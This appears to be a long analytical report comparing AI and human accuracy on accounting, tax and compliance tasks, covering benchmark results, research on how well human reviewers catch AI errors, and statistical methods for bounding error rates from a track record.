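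APEX-Accounting is harder than an ordinary month of bookkeeping. Benchek and colleagues began with 599 candidate tasks, on which leading models scored consistently well, and kept the companies on whose tasks three of those models scored lowest. So 56.4 percent is not an estimate of how an AI system would do on a typical close. But they also removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for clarification. Accountants often have to do this, and the benchmark doesn't show whether AI models do it well.

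### What accountants score on month-end tasks

In October 2026, Mercor published *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), which compares accountants with AI on simplified versions of four APEX-Accounting tasks. The 12 licensed CPAs had an average of about five and a half years' experience. They scored about 37 percent on average, and individual attempts ranged from zero to about 90 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 of its attempts. It finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the model's perfect scores left no room for improvement.

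AI has improved quickly on these tasks. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o scored close to zero, and its o3 model passed the accountants' average in the spring of 2025. At the start of that year, the accountants would still have scored higher.

The accountants' score is low partly because the tasks were originally designed to make AI models fail. They contain realistic details that are easy to miss, and one overlooked number can make several later answers wrong. The people who wrote the tasks had expected a junior accountant to score 30 percent and a mid-level one 55 percent. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and had never worked for the companies. Barton doesn't claim the result makes accountants replaceable, because the tasks test what AI models do best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions.

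Another check by Benchek and colleagues seems to point the opposite way. They asked independent experts to solve 20 of the full, unsimplified tasks, which the experts had not seen before, from scratch using only the request and the company's files. The experts' answers differed from the official ones on 3 of 276 criteria, or 1.1 percent. The 98.9 percent agreement shouldn't be treated as a human score, because the check was meant to find mistakes in the answer key and the paper doesn't report how long the experts took. The experts also didn't work under the conditions of Barton's study, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

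Still, the gap between 37 and 99 percent suggests that human accuracy on this work depends heavily on who does it and under what conditions. A company deciding whether to rely on AI should compare it with its own staff, working with their usual deadlines, colleagues and knowledge of the business, but neither study made that comparison.

It's also unclear how far Opus 5's perfect score extends beyond four simplified tasks. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* describes a later version of the full benchmark, with 100 tasks instead of 160. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the leader on that version, meeting 71.5 percent of the criteria, followed by Fable 5.2 with 70.4 percent. Because the tasks changed, the rise from 56.4 percent can't all count as progress. Mercor also says that even the best models fully complete only a small share of the tasks on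 the first try.

Neither OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is among the five leaders that Mercor lists for accounting. Both do well on GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, where Mercor scores Opus 5.5 at 88.3 percent and Astra at 86.7 percent. But Benchek and colleagues counted only five of the 220 public GDPval tasks as covering the work of accountants and auditors, so these scores are very weak evidence of how well the models do bookkeeping.

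### The same model, with very different scores

DualEntry, which sells accounting software, runs a benchmark of 101 questions split almost evenly among eight categories: transaction classification, journal entries, bills owed, invoices to customers, bank reconciliation, financial reporting, month-end close and general accounting knowledge. Each answer is marked right or wrong. In *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*, Abaza (2026) reports that SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 came first among 42 models with 84.2 percent. Two models tied for second with 83.2 percent, one question behind. DualEntry gives no human score.

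Abaza also gives only overall scores, so Grok's 16 wrong answers could be spread evenly over the eight categories or include every question on bank reconciliation.

A bigger problem is that the scores aren't stable. DualEntry's leaderboard puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 38.6 percent, while Abaza's article from August 2026 puts it at 80.2 percent. Neither page explains the difference. If both figures are for the same model, the most likely cause is a change in the test or in the software around the model, such as its instructions and tools. This instability also makes progress on the benchmark hard to judge. The top score was 66 percent in an early edition, according to DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks*, and 77.3 percent in the edition covered by Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. Better models surely account for much of the rise,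 but perhaps not all of it.

Results also vary between benchmarks. Opus 5 had a perfect score on Mercor's four simplified tasks but scored 72.3 percent on DualEntry's questions, below the older Opus 4.6. A model's benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how well a vendor's product will perform. Performance also depends on the product's instructions, its tools and the data it can access, so someone has to test the whole system on the work it will actually do.

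### Tax returns

*GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper* (Kurkiewicz, 2026) describes a test that Vineyard Finance, a British firm, ran on its own books. GLM 5.2, an AI model whose weights are public, prepared a quarterly value-added tax return from 59 transactions. It took 68 minutes, cost $2.73 and came within 7 pence of the return that people had prepared.

This result is impressive for the price, but it can't show whether the AI is as accurate as a bookkeeper. The ground truth was a set of books that one person at the firm had prepared and another had verified, so the people scored 100 percent by definition and the AI could at best tie with them. The people had also searched mailboxes for invoices and asked suppliers for missing ones, while the model received the invoices along with notes about anything it couldn't have worked out from them. The firm also checked six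 details of each transaction, because a total can be nearly right when errors cancel out.

AI seems to do much worse on American income tax returns, at least when the model has to do all the arithmetic itself. In TaxCalcBench, a test discussed in Accounting Today, the tax-software company Column Tax gives a model a taxpayer's details in structured form and asks it to calculate a federal return without tax software. The best model got roughly a third of returns strictly correct. That score dates from when DualEntry's leader scored about 79 percent, so it predates the newest models.

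TaxCalcBench is a good reason not to let a language model calculate tax unaided, but it doesn't measure how well a model would do if it collected the facts and left the calculation to a tax program. That would be a more sensible way for a company to use one. Tax preparers also use software, and many would probably make mistakes without it.

### Compliance tasks and bank alerts

*Where in the Loop?* (Holmes, 2025) reports how six AI models performed on 120 compliance tasks. EQS Group, a compliance-software company where Holmes directs ethics strategy, ran the test. On clear, rule-based tasks such as classifying policies or ranking risks, the models routinely scored above 90 percent. On data analysis, the best model scored 88 percent and the worst 28 percent. The two strongest models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, scored above 85 percent overall.

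One series of tasks followed the review of a possible conflict of interest. The models reliably categorised an employee's disclosure and sent it to the right person, but did worse when they had to say what further information the company needed or recommend corrective action. Holmes concludes that people should concentrate on decisions with serious legal or ethical consequences, such as closing a case or making an exception to sanctions screening, rather than check every output. This sounds sensible, but the test measured only the AI, so it can't show that a compliance officer would have done better on the harder tasks. The models tested are also more than a year old, and Holmes says scores had risen by 17 percentage points in nine months.

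None of these tests covers a bank's money-laundering alerts. The closest is τ³-Banking, made by the AI company Sierra. It tests customer support, including payment disputes, using about 700 linked policy documents. The best model on Mercor's leaderboard scores 59.8 percent. However, handling a disputed card payment is a different task from recognising money laundering, and this test also has no human score.

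A bank would have difficulty testing whether AI handles alerts more accurately than analysts, because it seldom learns whether a closed alert was really innocent. Scoring the AI on how often it agrees with analysts' past decisions would reward it for repeating their mistakes. If the analysts got 5 percent of the alerts wrong, a perfect system would score 95 percent, below the 100 percent scored by a system that copied every mistake. For a fair comparison, the bank would need to check the AI's and the analysts' decisions against the findings of experienced investigators who had examined a sample of alerts much more thoroughly than usual.

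### Official figures on human error

Advocates of AI sometimes point out that people in finance make a lot of mistakes. Official statistics support this, but none measures the share of entries or decisions that people get wrong.

Audit inspection results are a poor benchmark for comparing human and AI accuracy, though they are the most tempting one. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects a selection of audits and publishes the share with serious deficiencies. It chooses many of them because they look risky, so the share is probably higher than for audits in general. A deficiency usually means that the auditors didn't gather enough evidence to support their opinion, and the accounts may still be correct. The share also counts whole audits, each of which involves thousands of checks and judgments, so a deficiency in one audit out of three doesn't mean that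 auditors got a third of their checks wrong.

A company restates its accounts when it discovers a material misstatement in figures it has already published. Counting restatements makes people look more accurate than they are, because the count leaves out small errors and any large ones that nobody has found.

Error rates for paid tax preparers come from tax authorities that re-examine returns and from investigators who pose as clients. These checks are closer to a real accuracy test, but a whole return counts as wrong if one line is wrong, and that line may be wrong because the client hid income. Authorities also tend to examine returns that look suspicious, and investigators usually make few undercover visits.

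Published accounts and audits, and many tax returns, have already been through human review, whereas the benchmarks score an AI model's work before anyone checks it. A high restatement rate would therefore suggest that reviewers had missed errors as well as that preparers had made them. That would weaken the case for keeping the same kind of review, but it wouldn't show that AI work needs no review.

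### From one entry to a set of books

Even a reliable accuracy figure for single entries can be misleading about a whole set of books. If a system gets each entry right with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, it gets all of *n* entries right with probability *aⁿ*. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the chance that 1,000 entries are all correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of getting all 1,000 right, the system could make only about one error per 19,500 entries. The imaginary company posts 50,000 entries a month, so at 99.9 percent accuracy it should expect about 50 errors a month and will almost never have a month without any.

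People have the same problem to a greater degree. A clerk who gets 99 percent of entries right has about one chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000 entries without an error. This is a reason to check totals and balances as well as entries, whoever prepares them, but not a reason to prefer people to AI.

Real errors are rarely independent, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the 1,000 entries come in 100 groups of ten, and the entries in each group are either all correct or all wrong. With the same 99.9 percent accuracy, the chance of a perfect set rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. The expected number of errors is still one, but errors now come in tens, so a company that processes one set a month would see many months with no errors and occasionally a month with ten or more.

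The models in APEX-Accounting show the same clustering. The median task has ten criteria. If Fable 5 had met each criterion independently with a probability of 56.4 percent, it would have completed a task with ten criteria about once in 300 attempts. Across all tasks, it succeeded in nearly one attempt in ten.

Some errors are also much easier to find later than others. If the software enters the wrong amount for a payment, the ledger won't match the bank statement, and someone will look for the difference. If it books the right amount to the wrong expense account, the bank reconciliation still works and the error can go unnoticed for years. Transaction classification produces this second kind of error, and AI is only slightly better at it than accountants who don't know the business.

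The table compares AI with people on each kind of work.

| Work | Best AI result | Human result | Where AI stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying transactions without company history | 81%, or 87% with extra tools and context (Digits) | 79.1% (Hapke and colleagues) | Slightly ahead |
| Classifying transactions with company history | 97.8%, by the tester's own product (Digits) | None | Unmeasured against people |
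| Four simplified month-end tasks | 100% (Barton) | About 37% | Far ahead of CPAs new to the company |
| Full month-end tasks | 71.5% of criteria in the later version (Mercor) | No score, but experts matched 273 of 276 criteria in a check of the original answers (Benchek and colleagues) | Probably behind careful experts |
| Mixed accounting questions | 84.2% (Abaza) | None | Unmeasured against people |
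| One small value-added tax return | Within 7 pence (Kurkiewicz) | Served as the ground truth | Close, but the test couldn't show AI ahead |
| US income tax calculated without tax software | About a third of returns strictly correct (Accounting Today) | None | Unmeasured against people, and too inaccurate to use alone |
| Mixed compliance tasks | Above 85% (Holmes) | None | Unmeasured against people |
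| Money-laundering alerts | None in these tests | None in these tests | Unmeasured |

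## How well people catch AI errors

The worked cases above assumed that a reviewer catches 60 percent of the system's errors. Whether real reviewers do that well depends on four steps, and an error gets through if any of them fails. Suppose the AI system records the $900 forklift repair as equipment instead of an expense. The reviewer must first notice that the entry needs checking. They then need information from outside the system, such as the supplier's invoice, because the AI's summary of that invoice may contain the same mistake. Next, they must recognize that restoring a machine to working order is an expense. Finally, they must change the entry or send it back.

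If a reviewer who reaches any of the four steps has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at it, the detection rate is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If the reviewer notices only half of the doubtful entries, the rate falls to 36 percent, and perfect knowledge of the accounting rules would then raise it only to about 41 percent. A company that wants better review therefore has to find out which step is failing.

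### Noticing that something is wrong

People often fail to notice errors because they trust the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studies AI models that check software for security flaws, summarises earlier research on people and distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes. A clerk makes an error of commission by approving the equipment entry because the software suggested it, and an error of omission by paying a duplicate invoice because it wasn't on the software's list of exceptions.

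Experts and trained reviewers can still be misled by AI errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people had been trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

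Errors are also harder to notice when they are rare. If the system gets one entry in a thousand wrong, a reviewer who checks 400 entries a day meets an error about every two and a half days. The reviewer probably comes to expect correct entries and pays less attention. A more accurate system could therefore reduce the share of errors the reviewer catches, even though there are fewer errors to catch. Bank analysts who review money-laundering alerts face a similar problem. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95 percent of these alerts are false positives, so an analyst has good reason to expect that the next one will be too.

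Some errors never reach a reviewer. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested AI models on alerts about customers whose names resemble those on public sanctions lists. The models compared dates of birth correctly in 98.3 to 98.5 percent of alerts, which the paper describes as too inaccurate for a step that decides whether a listed person passes. Analysts see only the alerts that the AI escalates, so the paper recommends that banks draw their samples for human review from the alerts the AI cleared.

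### A test with planted errors

In the most informative recent experiment on the later steps, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that the workers believed an AI system had extracted, and they had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had actually written the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

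The workers caught 82 percent of errors such as confusing two digits, and about 77 percent of errors where the figure came from the wrong cell of the table, such as another year. But they caught only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. To see that one suggestion was correct, workers had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and 79 percent wrongly overrode it.

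Accounting errors differ in the same way. A reviewer can catch a $900 invoice entered as $9,000 by comparing two numbers, but has to know a rule to see that a repair shouldn't be recorded as equipment. If accountants resemble these workers, they are worst at catching misclassified entries, which bank reconciliation also misses.

Accountants surely know accounting rules better than online workers know emissions rules, so 31 percent is probably too low for them. But more than half of the suggestions that counted were wrong. An accountant checking a good system would see far fewer errors and might watch less closely, so 82 percent could be too high.

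Beck and colleagues also tested whether people review differently when correcting an error takes more effort. Half of the workers only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right figure. Having to enter the figure led people to reject fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 68 percent with the extra task and 66 percent without it. In accounts payable, approving an entry may take one click, while rejecting it can mean finding the right account, writing a reason and asking a colleague. The extra effort probably makes reviewers too willing to approve, but it also discourages careless changes.

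### Accountants using AI

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied accountants who use generative AI in their normal work. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies, with data from a firm that makes AI accounting software. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI’s impact on CPAs*, the survey asked accountants about their work over three consecutive weeks, including hours billed, clients served and time spent on each task.

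The accountants who used AI closed the books 7.5 days sooner than those who did not. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that they finished almost within two weeks of the end of the month. They also spent about 3.5 fewer hours a week on data entry and supported 55 percent more clients in a given week, although CFO Brew (2025) notes that the total number of unique clients did not differ significantly.

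These results don't establish that AI caused the faster close. Choi and Xie acknowledge in the study's registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), that the accounting firms chose for themselves whether to use AI, and well-run firms may be quicker both to adopt software and to close their books. Nearly all surveyed accountants used the partner's software, according to the economics blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). The post also describes a pilot experiment that avoids self-selection by assigning AI help at random. Participants who received the help categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those who did not.

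A faster close also doesn't mean the books are right. Choi and Xie measured reporting quality by counting the accounts that companies used to categorise transactions, and found 12 percent more with AI. More detail makes the reports more useful, but extra accounts also create more chances to put a transaction in the wrong one.

The software attaches a confidence score to each suggestion. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that senior accountants step in when the score drops, while junior staff are more likely to accept the output even when the software has flagged it as uncertain. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants may also underuse good suggestions. According to MIT Sloan, accountants in general tend to follow the AI on uncertain transactions when it suggests diverging categories.

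A warning flag helps accountants notice a possible error, but it doesn't help them decide what the entry should be. A junior accountant who doesn't know the right account can't replace the AI's choice with a better one. The seniors' advantage also depends on the AI's confidence score, because they get no signal to step in when a wrong entry has a high score. These results are not detection rates, because the researchers observed who intervened but did not compare every entry with a verified answer.

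Loss of skill could weaken the next generation of reviewers. Green cites research from as early as 1983 that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and erode people's skills. In Accounting Today, the columnist who builds audit software asks who will develop the judgment to lead an audit if young accountants only supervise autonomous systems. The worry is plausible, especially since Choi and Xie's senior accountants used the software much better, but the columnist's question is not evidence of skill loss, and the columnist sells a competing kind of AI. Juniors may also learn faster if they spend less time on data entry.

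Auditors sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In an account published by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), researchers describe two of their experiments, in which auditors received advice from a specialist. The auditors thought the specialist was less competent and the advice was worse when the specialist had relied on AI, even though the qualifications and conclusions were identical. The effect disappeared when the auditors first reflected on their strongest professional skills. Gies College of Business (2026) explains this reaction as a defence by people who feel that AI threatens the value of what they know. An auditor who reacts this way might catch more AI errors but would also reject more correct work.

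There is less evidence from financial crime. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six experienced investigators rated AI-drafted suspicious activity reports and estimated time savings of 61 percent. They judged the drafts' accuracy, but the study did not test whether they would catch planted errors.

### Whether people improve on a better system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), mentioned earlier, compared people, AI and the two together by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*, so that tests with different scales could be compared.

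On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does.

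In the paper's example of fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people who saw the AI's answer 69 percent. Out of 100 answers, the AI got 27 wrong and people who saw its answers got 31 wrong. So they must have changed at least four correct answers to wrong ones, plus one more for every AI error they caught. In another example, on bird photographs, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people with the AI 90 percent. There, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors.

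Most of the AI systems in that analysis came before today's generative models. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated it with 420 papers on generative AI only. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the agreement with the earlier analysis is hard to dismiss, because the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

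This is strong evidence against assuming that a reviewer will improve on a more accurate system, but weaker evidence that reviewing accounting entries does harm. The experiments vary widely, and many asked people to make a prediction or judgment without a document that could settle the matter. A reviewer who can open the invoice is in a better position than someone guessing whether a hotel review is fake. The averages also don't weight errors by how much they cost.

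Bankers may also overrule AI less often than the averages suggest. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment at a large European savings bank in which a banker had the final say over AI-based investment advice. The results went against the concern that people with the final say override the AI inefficiently.

### Adding more approvers

A company that distrusts a single reviewer may add more. If three reviewers each miss 40 percent of errors independently, only 6.4 percent get past all three. But reviewers who share a false belief miss the same errors.

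In August 2020, Citibank, which was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $8 million in interest. It instead sent about $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the loan. Three people had approved the transfer. A federal trial court in New York found that all three believed a setting in the loan software would keep the principal inside the bank, when the software needed two more settings to do so. The software was conventional and did what its users told it to do. The approvers missed the error because none of them had information that would have exposed the misunderstanding they shared. Some lenders refused to return the money, and Citibank had to litigate until an appeals court ruled in its favour in 2022.

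A colleague can also make people work less carefully. In *The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance*, accounting students who stood in for inexperienced auditors performed significantly worse when they divided the work with a colleague than when they divided it with technology. A second approver could easily have the same effect if each person assumes the other has checked properly, although the study tested dividing a task rather than approving someone else's work.

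Large firms with plenty of reviewers have let AI errors through. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm had to correct a report it had written for the government. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* says that the report cited studies that did not exist, misquoted a judge and contained a false reference to a court decision. An expert in welfare law noticed the errors after the report was published. The revised version disclosed that Deloitte had used generative AI for part of it, and the government said that the main substance had not changed. Any review Deloitte did before delivery did not include looking up every reference, which takes little judgment but requires checking sources outside the document.

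it-daily reports that Ernst & Young withdrew a cybersecurity report after GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, found that more than 70 percent of its citations were wrong or invented. Tax advisers have the same problem. Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* uses *Clinco*, a 2026 case in the United States Tax Court, to warn them about legal authorities that AI has made up.

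Such cases prove that review can fail, but not how often, because invented references that reviewers delete before publication don't make the news. Surveys have the same gap. In Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26 percent of respondents said that AI errors had reached their board or people outside the organisation. That figure is worrying, but it doesn't show how many errors the organisations' reviewers stopped.

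### When review excuses a bad system

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including laws, proposed laws and official guidance, and found that they rely on people to oversee the algorithms, which most research suggests people do badly. For example, London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from the recommendations of risk-scoring software, but typically made the outcome worse by doing so.

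Green also argues that if officials believe a person will catch the mistakes, they may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected. The vendor can advertise the algorithm's accuracy and, when it fails, blame the employee who approved the result. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it merely a "second opinion". Green writes about government but says that much of his analysis applies elsewhere, and a company that sells software with 80 percent accuracy and an approval button could use the same defence.

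The evidence in some fields is still thin. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, calls human oversight the part of responsible AI in investigations that is proposed most often and evaluated least.

Green probably underestimates how well people can correct algorithms. He himself mentions that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and people corrected most of the AI's mistakes in the test on bird photographs. But he is right that nobody should rely on reviewers before measuring how much they help. He also doesn't propose leaving decisions to algorithms. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before using it. The nearest equivalent in a company would be requiring the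 controller to show the audit committee a measured detection rate before treating review as an internal control.

### Ways to improve review

The natural reply to Green is that companies can design review better, for example by hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has reached their own. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced people's reliance on wrong advice. This method takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the work instead of checking it, but it can expose many errors. If the AI gets 2 percent of 10,000 entries wrong, the analyst gets 5 percent wrong, and their errors are independent, exactly one of them is wrong on 680 entries. Someone can settle those by going back to the documents, leaving only about ten entries on which both are wrong. More would remain if the two tended to misread the same invoices.

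Simpler ways of making people think have weaker support. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts in AI-assisted writing that drew users' attention to the assumptions in an AI's plan, asked what-if questions about it, or did both. Users who got the assumptions prompt were best at telling whether the AI's work contained errors. They did significantly better than users who got the what-if questions, but not significantly better than users who got no prompt.

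Showing reviewers the evidence beside each claim looks more promising. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt-collection cases met the legal requirements for a judgment when the other side hadn't responded. An AI assistant that cited the relevant documents raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by 24 to 34 percent. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research that may explain why. In that research, explanations can make people rely too much on AI, but they help when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An accounting system could show the invoice line that supports each entry, which would be more useful than a fluent explanation of why the entry is right.

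More AI help doesn't always improve checking. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Hammar and Jansson (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to teams that tried to reproduce published results and find coding errors. Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant did better than teams led by ChatGPT, but no better than teams without it.

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers catch more errors when they have fewer items and more time for each. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people stuck more closely to the AI's suggestion when they had little time. In their own experiment, time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated before they adjusted for other differences between workers. After the adjustment, slower workers were more accurate and let fewer errors through, but also rejected more correct answers. The experiment did not assign workers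 different amounts of time, so the slower ones may just have been more careful. Reviewing fewer items also helps only if those items include the costly errors, which depends on how the company chooses them.

Dividing the work differently may help more than slowing it down. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when each handled separate parts of a task. The researchers call the result exploratory, but it fits the forklift example. Software can compare the amounts on the invoice and the entry, while the accountant asks the warehouse whether the repair worked.

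A bonus for accuracy had no effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because it was only 75 pence and went to the top tenth of workers. But people with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct answers. A company might have sceptical staff review its large payments, provided that a second person has to confirm any change.

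A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some of its own. It would add entries it knows are wrong to a reviewer's queue, block them from posting, and count how many the reviewer sends back. It should also count how many correct entries the reviewer sends back, since a reviewer who rejects everything would have a perfect detection rate. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a careful test of this kind for machine-learning researchers. Eight reviewers had an hour to find 36 errors planted in a research paper written by AI, with or without an AI system to help. They had to locate and explain each error, which makes it harder to get credit for a vague suspicion. Eight people are too few to compare the two groups reliably, but a finance department could repeat a similar test every month.

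Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. If the system gets one entry in a thousand wrong and the company plants errors in one in a hundred, reviewers will meet errors about eleven times as often. This benefit is unproven, because these experiments used planted errors only to measure how well people catch them. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones. A company that plants swapped digits may find that its reviewers catch four out of five, and never learn that they miss most of the repairs wrongly booked as equipment.

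## What a track record can prove

The break-even rule needs the system's error rate, which a company can only estimate from a track record of how many entries someone checked and how many were wrong. A bad system can have a clean record for a while by luck, so the company needs to know how long a clean record must be before luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

### From a clean record to an upper bound

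Suppose a system gets each entry wrong with probability *p*, and one error doesn't change the chance of another. The chance that it gets *n* entries right in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1 percent, that chance is about 37 percent for 1,000 entries and 5 percent for 3,000.

It would therefore be surprising to see 3,000 clean entries in a row from a system that errs once in a thousand, and more surprising from a worse one. Statisticians call 0.1 percent the 95 percent upper bound on this system's error rate. To find the bound for *n* clean entries, they set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. When *n* is more than about 30, the bound is very close to 3/*n*, so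 it is about 1 percent after 300 clean entries, 0.1 percent after 3,000 and 0.01 percent after 30,000.

The 95 percent describes how often the method works. If a company calculated such bounds for many systems, the bound would be below the true error rate at most one time in 20. The figure doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that this particular system's error rate is below 0.1 percent, because that chance also depends on what the company knew about the system beforehand.

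A short track record with no errors proves very little. For example, the 20 error-free packets of work in *Counting the Bandages* rule out only error rates above about 14 percent.

Real records usually contain some errors, and each one raises the bound.

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Bound with 3,000 entries | Entries needed to show less than 0.1% | Entries needed to show less than 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
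| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 0.10% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 0.16% | 4,740 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 0.21% | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.75/*n* | 0.26% | 7,750 | 77,500 |

A test that allows no errors often rejects good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, has only about a 22 percent chance of processing 3,000 entries without a mistake. To make rejecting such a system less likely, a company needs a longer test that allows a few errors. With about 19,400 entries and up to 12 errors allowed, the system would pass about four times in five, while a system right at the 0.1 percent limit would pass only one time in 20.

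The company has to choose the length of the test in advance. Suppose it plans to check 3,000 entries, finds one error and decides to continue to 4,740. A system right at the limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent. Vendors can distort the evidence even more by choosing which results to publish. If 20 customers each check 3,000 entries from a system that makes one error per thousand, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them finds no errors, and the vendor will probably advertise that customer's result.

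How burdensome these sample sizes are depends on the work. The break-even error rate for a routine entry was about 1 percent, so 300 clean entries would be enough. If a careful check takes ten minutes and costs $10, checking them would cost $3,000, a small fraction of the cost of reviewing every routine entry for a month. Testing 40 categories separately would take 12,000 checks and cost $120,000, which is still affordable for a company that would otherwise keep paying reviewers.

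For the very large entries, the break-even rate was about one error in 12,000. Showing that a system is better than that takes 36,000 entries without an error, which would take a company with ten such entries a month 300 years to collect. Statistical evidence can therefore support autonomy for frequent, low-value work, but it adds almost no support when the work is rare and high-value.

### When the amounts differ

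Counting entries gives a $40 taxi ride the same weight as a $5 million payment. If the imaginary company picks 300 of its 50,000 monthly entries at random, it has only about a 6 percent chance of picking any of the ten very large ones.

Auditors deal with this through monetary-unit sampling, which samples individual dollars in the ledger rather than entries. They list the entries with a running total, choose a random starting point and pick dollars at a fixed interval from there. They then check in full every entry that contains a picked dollar. For example, if five invoices total $50,000, the interval is $10,000 and the random start is the 4,000th dollar, they pick the 4,000th, 14,000th, 24,000th, 34,000th and 44,000th dollars and check the invoices that contain them.

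| Invoice | Amount | Position in the running total | Picked dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,000 | 1 to 2,000 | None |
| B | $9,000 | 2,001 to 11,000 | 4,000th |
| C | $1,000 | 11,001 to 12,000 | None |
| D | $30,000 | 12,001 to 42,000 | 14,000th, 24,000th and 34,000th |
| E | $8,000 | 42,001 to 50,000 | 44,000th |

The auditor checks three of the five invoices, but these cover $47,000 of the $50,000. Invoice D is larger than the interval, so the auditor would have selected it from any starting point. Invoice C had a one in ten chance of being selected.

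If the sample contains no errors, the rule of 3/*n* now applies to dollars, and the upper bound on the total overstatement is three times the interval. Suppose the company's routine entries total $20 million a month and its ten very large ones total $50 million. With an interval of $83,333, the sample would include all ten large entries and about 240 routine ones. If all of them are correct, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the month's entries overstate the true amounts by less than $250,000.

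Each error in the sample counts in proportion to its size. If a sampled $1,000 entry should have been $600, it is 40 percent wrong. A first error of 100 percent would raise the bound by 1.74 intervals (4.74 for one error minus 3.00 for none). This one raises it by 40 percent of that, or about $58,000, to about $308,000.

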